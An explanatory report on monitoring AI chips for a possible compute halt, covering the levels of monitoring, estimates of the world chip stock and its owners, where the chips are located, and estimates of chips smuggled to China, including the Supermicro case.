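# How many AI chips could be brought under monitoring, and how quickly

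## What it means to bring AI chips under monitoring

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built or mainly sold for training and running large AI models. In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numerical settings, until the model performs well on a huge body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both take far more arithmetic than ordinary processors can do in a useful time, so a government that controls AI chips has some control over who can build advanced AI. Proposals for a compute halt, which is an agreed or imposed stop to large-scale AI training enforced through control of the chips, are based on this control.

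To enforce a halt to AI development, an authority has to know where AI chips are and what they are doing. There are millions of these chips, some in huge buildings visible from the air and others in places their owners would rather keep secret. The kind of halt that is possible depends on how many chips the authority could find and how soon.

### Why plans for a halt go through chips

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call compute (computing capacity) the main point at which governments could intervene. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants AI development halted, so they have a stake in a halt looking feasible. Their reasoning holds up regardless. AI progress also depends on better algorithms, but chips are easier to track because they are physical objects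 that have to be made, sold and plugged in, while a researcher can carry an algorithm across a border in her head.

A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a developer at the frontier needs thousands of them. During training the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers network them into a cluster, a set of AI chips that can work on one task. Only a handful of companies design the leading chips. According to Barnett and colleagues, a few dozen factories worldwide produce advanced chips, and these factories depend on specialised machines and materials.

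Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both data centres and chips, but they expect the chip count to be more reliable. The supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch, while a determined state may be able to hide a data centre. Improving methods of distributed training, which spread one training run over several sites, also mean that no single site has to be large. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a holding that could contribute to a big run alongside others like it.

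Which chips need monitoring can change over time, because as algorithms improve, a given result takes fewer chips and weaker chips become good enough. MIRI's *Summary* of that work, written for a general audience, puts most ordinary processors and most graphics cards outside data centres below the level that needs monitoring for now, but acknowledges that states would have to change that level later. A complete count could then become incomplete even if no chips changed hands.

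### Units: FLOP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that peak they reach in practice, and by the running time in seconds. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of peak for 90 days, perform about

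10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Five thousand chips would reach the same total in 180 days. The number of chips an authority can miss and still enforce a legal limit on training FLOP therefore depends on how long the hidden chips could run before someone noticed.

Chips differ widely in speed, so a plain count misleads. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, the amount of any chip that matches one Nvidia H100. Suppose a company owns 3,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, 1,000 H100s and 2,000 newer B200s. An A100 has about a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a B200 about two and a quarter times that speed. The fleet comes to

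3,000 × 1/3 + 1,000 + 2,000 × 2.25 = 6,500 H100-equivalents.

An authority that found every H100 and B200 but none of the A100s would have located half of the company's chips and about 85% of its computing capacity, so claims about the share of "chips" found can differ by that much depending on the unit. Converting chips to computing capacity is also rough, because the ratios change with the number format and arithmetic speed leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as one H100 because it does the same arithmetic, although it has considerably more memory, which helps in running large models.

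### Four levels of monitoring

"Monitoring" can mean anything from listing a chip in a spreadsheet to fitting it with a device that can stop it from working. Most proposals fall into four levels.

| Level | What is in place | What the authority can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | A record of the chip's owner, place and number | Someone reported this chip at this address on this date |
| Secured | Inspectors, seals or cameras at the site | The chip is still there, or is still switched off |
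| Use-verified | Outside checks on the work of running chips | The chip has not done forbidden work |
| Remotely governed | Functions in the chip itself that report on or limit its use | The chip is where it should be, or within its limits, with no inspector on site |

Registration can draw on manufacturers' and distributors' sales records and on declarations by owners. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of shipments as highly ready, meaning that it faces no technical hurdle. But a register can quickly go out of date, because an owner can resell chips or move them elsewhere the next day. The authority also learns little about who uses the chips from their address, because customers rent chips over the internet. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this point in November 2026, to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American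 chips in other countries' data centres.

Securing the chips keeps the record of them current after the date it was made. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips, check for tampering and install cameras. MIRI compares this to the START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear weapons sites. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin at once. The inspections require access, and whether a government would grant it is a political matter rather than a technical one.

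Verifying how chips are used is much harder than counting them, because outsiders have to learn something about the computation itself, for example by auditing logs or re-running a sample of the declared work.

Remote governance would monitor chips without on-site visits. In location verification, for instance, a chip could respond to signals from several servers around the world, and the delay in its responses would show roughly where it is. The chip signs its responses with a secret digital key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart identify this key as the main weakness, since anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based location tracking their lowest grade for readiness, which they reserve for technologies without a working prototype.

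A higher level of monitoring does not always tell the authority more about a chip. A remotely governed chip may report its location but nothing about its work, so the authority would know less about it than about a use-verified chip in a building with inspectors on site. The fourth level differs from the others mainly in who does the monitoring.

### Switching chips off, or permitting some uses

A halt that switches chips off requires only the second level of monitoring. A chip without power can't compute anything, so inspectors don't have to determine what kind of computation it is running. They need a chip count, seals, cameras and perhaps an electricity meter reading. Because they don't need to see code or weights, which companies and governments guard closely, owners have less reason to refuse them entry.

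Once the agreement allows some uses, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The obvious compromise would let existing models keep answering requests (inference) but ban the training of new ones. Inspectors would then need to check an owner's claim that a cluster only does inference, because most chips that run models can also train them, as MIRI points out. Barnett and colleagues note that inference may also need restricting where existing models are already dangerous, for instance if they can carry out AI research on their own.

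Small gaps in such checks also add up. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 5% equals 500 chips running continuously. A hundred such data centres would leave the equivalent of 50,000 chips unaccounted for, even though every chip was registered and on camera. Pooling that capacity across a hundred sites would be slow and awkward, but progress in distributed training makes it less so. If the same sites were powered off with their seals intact, they would contribute no unexplained computing.

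Barnett and colleagues grade monitoring or restriction "at the datacenter level" as highly ready, but this category includes both kill-switches, which are simple, and attempts to infer a chip's work from outside measurements such as power draw. Scher and Thiergart expect inference from power draw to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, and they call the trusted computing facility needed for re-running "a tall order". Scher is an author of both papers, so the high grade probably reflects the simpler tools in the category.

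Switching everything off would deprive businesses, hospitals and governments of services they rely on, and pressure for exemptions would start on the first day. Barnett and colleagues leave both forms open and make the choice depend on how far verification methods have advanced. That suggests an authority would first shut down what it can reach, then readmit particular uses as it learns to check them. The speed of the first step depends on finding and securing chips, and the speed of the second depends on research into verification.

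### Known to Beijing, unknown to Washington

So far "the authority" has meant whoever does the monitoring, but an agreement between states involves at least two authorities with different information. Domestic discovery is a state's search for the chips on its own territory. The state can demand company records, question importers, ask utilities about unusual loads and send in the police. International verification is the other states' check that this state has found and declared all its chips. The other states have none of these powers unless the agreement grants them. They are also checking on a government, whereas domestic discovery checks on companies. MIRI observes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law, so some tools designed for checking on a foreign government would be overkill for a company at home.

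Unlocated chips are working AI chips whose location is unknown to the authority that must monitor them, so their number can differ from one authority to another. Suppose China holds one million H100-equivalents of chips, and Beijing finds 950,000 but declares only 900,000. If American inspectors visited every declared site and confirmed all 900,000, the unlocated chips would amount to 50,000 H100-equivalents for Beijing and 100,000 for Washington. Washington could not tell which of these chips Beijing had missed and which it had withheld, because an honest government with a poor search could submit the same declaration as a cheating government with a thorough one.

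Outside records can narrow the gap. American officials can compare a Chinese declaration with Nvidia's sales, though smuggling makes that record incomplete. They have no comparable access to the sales records of Chinese chipmakers, whose share of China's stock may well be growing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Beijing would also struggle to check an American declaration, because American chips are spread over many private companies and their data centres abroad.

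An estimate of how many weeks a government would need to register nearly all the chips on its soil covers only domestic discovery. It doesn't include the time a rival would need to believe the result, which would probably be longer.

### The political setting in 2026

During 2026 these questions moved from research papers into politics. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for industry coordination on the speed of progress and for global cooperation. Any such arrangement needs a way to tell whether a rival has slowed down, and chips are an obvious thing to check. Also in September, the United States and China held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).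 The two governments then announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference between them is that the US text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both put the next exchange in November.

AI chips had little place in the talks, except as a source of friction. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the talks, expected the November session to cover the definition of serious risk, the rules for reporting incidents and wider participation in AI governance. New American limits on remote access came on 16 November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts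 to steer China-US relations* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen three days later, and CNA found no mention of AI chips in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

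UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, gave the 27th as the date of the November session. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place or what had come of it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Pressure for a halt was nonetheless growing in Washington. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and said that it could not wait until 2027.

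## How many AI chips exist and who holds them

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. By the start of December 2026, the total was probably around 45 million. Both figures are estimates, and their main public source is *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructs sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

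The 20 million figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), which adds up the database for 2022 to 2025. A few months earlier, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) gave the total as "more than 15 million". The lower figure probably stops a quarter earlier, because the Nvidia revenue table that Epoch AI used ran only to October 2025. Another quarter at the usual growth rate would bring it to about 19 million. The 45 million figure is an extrapolation from the growth rate.

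### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips but doesn't regularly publish how many of each model it sells. It does publish revenue. In the fiscal year to January 2025, its data-centre business took in $115.3 billion, and $102.3 billion of that was for computing hardware. Epoch AI divides this sum among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then works out for each model:

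number of chips = revenue from the model ÷ average price

Epoch AI converts its estimates of chip sales to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic and is now common for both training and inference. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022, with a 90% interval of 113,000 to 191,000. Those 148,000 chips equal about 47,000 H100-equivalents.

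Much of that uncertainty comes from prices, which large customers negotiate in private. Nvidia's competitor AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the price of AMD's main model that year at $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would mean 333,000 to 500,000 chips.

Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so they have no chip sales revenue from which to estimate the number of chips. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports its AI hardware revenue and has said that roughly 65–70% of it comes from custom AI chips. You et al. estimate Google's share of that revenue and divide it by a price per chip, which they calculate from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

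Of the estimates by You and colleagues, the one for Amazon is the weakest. Satellite images and company statements show about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi. They judge that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2 to 3 million. If the two sites held only a third, the total would be almost 4 million, which they think is unlikely given what is known about production. It takes about 1.5 Trainium2s to match an H100, so their central estimate of 2.5 million chips comes to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

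A simulation then draws many combinations of plausible prices and shares, and the estimate is the median result. Most intervals in Epoch AI's database extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The world total should be more precise, partly because errors for different chips can cancel out and partly because Nvidia, which makes up the largest part of it, has disclosed total shipments of its two main chip generations. An error of several million H100-equivalents is still quite possible.

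### How fast the stock grows

The capacity that chip makers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the cumulative stock growing at nearly the same pace, 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. At 2.5-fold a year, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to about 32 million by mid-2026 and 46 million by the end of November.

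Growth at this rate is about 8% a month, so each month of delay in late 2026 adds 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or a tenth of the total sold worldwide in the four years to the end of 2025.

A sudden acceleration looks unlikely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production is now the binding limit on how fast companies can add computing capacity, and that new factories take years to build. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, could raise the capacity of each chip sold, but Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in its quarter ending in July.

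Fast growth also makes it easier for an authority to build a register of chips. If the stock grew 2.6 times in a year, about 60% of the capacity in mid-2026 was less than a year old and had recent invoices and delivery records. If growth continued at that rate, an authority that recorded only new chips as they left the factories would have registered half of world capacity after nine months and three-quarters after eighteen. A compute halt that also stopped chip production would remove this advantage, and the authority would have to find the older chips.

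These figures measure peak arithmetic, which can understate the capacity to run models. Epoch's second index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long, multi-step tasks, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. By that measure, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up 50% of the world's peak arithmetic but 73% of its capacity for such tasks. The second index is less tested. When Epoch checked it on one model, a leading Blackwell chip produced about half the predicted output.

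### Seven American companies own about three-quarters

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has the largest share, around 25% according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and most of its capacity is in TPUs. The 20 million are divided roughly as follows.

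| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.25 | 1% |
| xAI | at least 0.2 | 1% |
| Chinese firms, without smuggled chips | about 1.3 | 6–7% |
| Everyone else | about 4 | 20% |

The lower rows are rougher than the upper ones. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, claimed the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in October 2025, according to Converge Digest (2025). The figure for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, covers only its first large data centre, Colossus 1, which Epoch AI puts at 200,000 in February 2025. It had certainly grown by December. The Chinese figure is inferred from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which states that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be a third of China's total.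 That leaves about 1.3 million that Chinese firms bought legally or made in China.

A government could register about 74% of the world's capacity by writing to the first seven companies in the table. The next three owners are probably Chinese firms or smaller cloud companies. If each of them holds as much as CoreWeave, the ten largest owners have 77%. Even if three Chinese firms held all of China's legal stock, the ten would have only 80%. The 74% figure is more useful because Washington can compel only the American companies to answer. Registration would provide only the first level of monitoring, since the authority would be relying on the companies' own reports of what they own and where it is.

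King gives a higher figure, with key American cloud providers accounting for about 16 million of the 20 million, or 80%. Her breakdown doesn't support this. She reaches 16 million by subtracting Chinese buyers and companies that don't rent out computing, such as Meta, from the total. The remainder includes every owner Epoch couldn't identify, many of whom are neither American nor cloud providers. The four large American clouds hold about 12 million of her 16 million. (Her list of names omits Amazon, but the sum only works with Amazon included.) CoreWeave and the unidentified owners share the other 4 million, which agrees with the table.

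Answers from the companies' own asset registers would be better than these estimates, because outsiders have only patchy evidence about who bought what. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024, whereas Meta had announced plans to buy 340,000. Epoch AI settles such conflicts by checking the estimates against each company's capital spending and Nvidia's statements about its largest customers.

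Deciding whom to ask about the chips can be harder than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that controls them, but the legal owner may be a joint venture with a property developer or outside investors, and the user is often a third party. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use, and by late 2026 Anthropic was using Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX. An authority compiling a register would do best to ask whoever runs the building. It would also have to ask the tenant to learn what the chips are doing.

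### The fifth with no named owner

Owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other" held about 4 million H100-equivalents. They include companies that run their own hardware, research institutions and state-backed "sovereign AI" projects. The sovereign projects took around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch. No public source divides the group further.

Most of these chips come from Nvidia, but its invoices may show only the first buyer because it often sells through server manufacturers and distributors. An authority would have to trace each batch from the server maker to the distributor to the customer, possibly across several countries, and do so again whenever someone had resold the chips. One request to Google covers 5 million H100-equivalents, while the same effort spent on a university might cover only 500 chips.

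The world total also includes chips smuggled into China, because Nvidia sold them. Epoch AI leaves them out of its Chinese figures, so they are counted under the wrong owner.

It is uncertain whether this fifth will grow. The five largest owners were gaining share until late 2025. But Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from other customers, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia sales for that quarter to 53%. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. Adding thousands of small buyers would slow down a register, while adding a few owners of Anthropic's size would hardly do so.

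### Where the chips are

American companies run data centres in many countries, so the location of chips has to be estimated separately from their ownership. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production figures that 72% of the capacity supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of each year's supply rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data.

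With a world stock of 32 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, these shares put about 23 million in the United States, 3 million in China and 6 million elsewhere. A deal between the United States and China would therefore leave nearly a fifth of world capacity in countries that had not signed. The uncovered share would be smaller in practice, because American companies own some of those chips and the US government can pressure those companies at home.

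China holds 18% of AI chips, almost twice its share of computing capacity, because its chips are weaker on average. Inspectors count and seal individual chips, so inspecting China's would take nearly twice as much work as its share of computing capacity suggests.

Estimates for China vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave an earlier estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, but claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated rented capacity at about 1.2 million, roughly a fifth of the Chinese total. That implies a total of about 6 million, with nearly 5 million inside China. The newer estimates are consistent, since ten per cent of a 46 million world stock would be 4.6 million, but ChinaTalk uses some of Epoch's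 data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The rented chips may be the easiest part of China's supply to find. About 94% of the foreign capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia could register those chips by visiting three addresses. The 94% figure excludes smaller sites, which Epoch doesn't track.

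### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. It produced about 450,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, according to estimates by You and colleagues. Those chips amount to 180,000 and 530,000 H100-equivalents, which together made up about 3.5% of the world total at the end of 2025 and more than half of what Chinese firms held legally.

You and colleagues had no revenue figure for Huawei's chips, so they combined estimates from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips, mostly the newer 910C model, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. The US Commerce Department gave only 200,000. You and colleagues suspect that the official figure covers only chips made entirely within China, because Huawei had relied on processor dies from the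 Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported memory. If the Commerce figure is instead the true total, their estimate for the year is too high by almost 400,000 H100-equivalents.

This uncertainty hardly changes the world total, but it matters for checks on China. If China declared that it made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, the public evidence could not show whether that figure was accurate or left out three-quarters of the year's output.

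Huawei's share of the world's AI chips seems likely to fall even if its output rises. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory. Huawei could produce more if Chinese memory makers raise their production. Even then, most of the chips missing from a worldwide register in the next two years would probably be Nvidia's.

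### How much outsiders can put on a map

Public sources reveal the locations of far fewer AI chips than company records could. The best-known attempt to map them, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), presents a dataset of large AI clusters that is now part of Epoch's data. The United States has about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China 15%. But the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the performance of all such clusters worldwide, according to *Epoch AI*, a trade brief by Tech Jacks Solutions that cites Epoch's documentation. If the same share applied to all AI chips at the end of 2025, the dataset would cover 2 to 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents.

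Some entries are also incomplete. In a later version, 482 of 786 clusters have both a confirmed location and performance data, according to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*. The Chinese entries include only systems that researchers could verify, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat them as a lower bound. China's 15% figure therefore depends as much on what Chinese owners publish as on what they have.

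Epoch AI also maintains a separate collection on the largest data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI says this collection too covers a minority of the world's stock, but the sites in it are large. The two Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about 870,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than 4% of the total sold by then. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Buildings of this size are hard to hide, even in China, where Epoch AI has published a capacity estimate for a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. That site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

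Satellite images show a building and its cooling equipment, which an analyst can use to estimate how much power the chips inside could use. The images don't show whether the halls are full or which model of chip they hold. A foreign government with its own satellites and informants presumably makes better estimates than Epoch, though how much better is secret. That government would still depend on the host country's records for medium-sized clusters, which look like any other data centre from above.

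### What the sales figures leave out

The largest group of chips that have been sold but aren't running is probably in warehouses and on building sites. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months. The stock is growing by 8% a month, so an average delay of two months would mean that 14% of all the capacity sold is not yet running. In late 2026 that would be over 6 million H100-equivalents, more than most estimates of the total in China. These chips have recent paperwork, so a register could include them quickly, but inspectors who visited only working data centres would miss them. Nvidia and other makers also hold unsold chips, which the sales figures don't include.

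Epoch AI's total is somewhat too high because it includes chips that have broken down or gone out of service. If the total has grown by an average of 2.5 times a year since the end of 2023, chips sold up to then make up about 7% of it in late 2026, which is the most they could add to the overcount even if all of them have failed. A monitoring authority would still need proof of destruction before removing chips from its register, because an owner who reports 5,000 chips as scrapped may have sold them.

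Epoch tracks five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller makers, including Chinese firms such as Cambricon, whose chips a halt would have to include. Epoch says these five account for the large majority of world capacity, but the share it misses is probably larger in China, where government policy favours domestic suppliers.

Epoch's count excludes consumer graphics cards because it covers only chips built for AI work in data centres. Gamers and small businesses own many millions of these cards, and the more powerful cards can run AI models and train small ones. They have less memory than data-centre chips and lack the fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one task, so MIRI leaves most of them outside its monitoring for now. If monitoring were extended to them, a register of companies would no longer be enough, because most of the added cards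 would be in people's homes.

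## Chips smuggled to China: the largest known gap in the records

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world stock at the time and a third of China's. Smuggled chips would make up less than a fifth of China's computing capacity at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

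The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese developers still wanted American chips, which are faster and have better software. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) count 22 notable AI models built entirely in China, only two of them with Chinese chips.

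The news site The Information uncovered a case in which a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any inspectors from Nvidia. The chips went on to China some weeks after they arrived.

### Counting the chips that went missing

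Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain, which Epoch AI calls diversion, and then reach a user in China, which it calls resale. Epoch makes one estimate of total smuggling from diversion and another from resale, and the two should roughly agree.

Epoch listed twelve cases of chip smuggling to China from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases involved about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. About 90% of that capacity comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the other involving chips apparently missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100-equivalents).

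Epoch says this sum is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. If only half of the Supermicro servers and none of the Megaspeed chips got there, the documented cases would total about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch is still almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, because journalists and investigators probably miss most smuggling. The documented cases therefore give a lower bound only if much smuggling has gone unnoticed, which is likely but unproven.

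To get from the known cases to a total, Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval. The calculation for diversion is roughly

smuggled total = alleged amount × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light.

Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. As an illustration, taking the midpoint of each range and adding the ten small cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch subtracts about a fifth for inaccurate reporting, which leaves 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is 600,000. Epoch's own median for this side of the estimate is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

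The range is wide almost entirely because the detection rate is uncertain. At a rate of 80%, the same 150,000 implies a total of about 190,000, and at 10% it implies 1.5 million. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch based its central value on research into tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% are. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

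That argument is reasonable, but a single detection rate doesn't suit a list well when two cases make up 90% of its total. If investigators find big schemes more easily than small ones, small sellers account for most of the undetected smuggling, and the true total is probably towards the low end. But one more undiscovered scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one would add over 100,000 H100-equivalents.

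### Counting the sellers in China

The resale estimate starts from journalists' visits to the Chinese market, where selling the chips is legal. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, though some described orders of several hundred or, in one case, 2,000.

In 2025 the Financial Times found a bigger trade, in which distributors sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months. During that period Washington blocked even the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* describes racks the size of a large suitcase at about $489,000 each, roughly 50% above the American price. Nvidia told the newspaper it had no evidence of diversion.

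Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips. Epoch assumes that these sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, the full simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

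The headline figure of 660,000 is a weighted average of the two simulations. It is closer to the resale result, even though Epoch gives more weight to diversion, because both sets of results include a few very high totals, and averaging them pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the two estimates have unrelated errors. However, they share some evidence, since five cases appear in both and some of the servers on sale in 2025 may have been the Supermicro ones. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

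### Why the estimate for 2024 was lower

In a paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch's figure of 660,000 is not directly comparable because it covers two years and measures computing capacity rather than the number of chips. Epoch compares its own medians with those of CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
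|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

For 2024, Epoch estimates about a quarter more smuggled chips than CNAS but over half more computing capacity, because it assumes that 83% were Hoppers and the rest older A100s, whereas CNAS assumed 67% were Hoppers. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells, each with the computing capacity of more than two H100s, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The estimates' intervals overlap heavily, but the estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

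Separately, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who reported their stock, those selling servers had an average of about 1,200 chips and those selling single cards had about 400, which would mean about 100,000 chips across all the listings. Some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals don't go through such sites. But a Chinese start-up founder independently put the number of H100s in the country at more than 100,000.

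Estimates of this trade can go out of date quickly. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

### Supermicro: the right serial numbers on the wrong machines

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send its AI servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. The prosecutors allege that most of the servers ended up in China, but they give a firm figure only for the $510 million worth that went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

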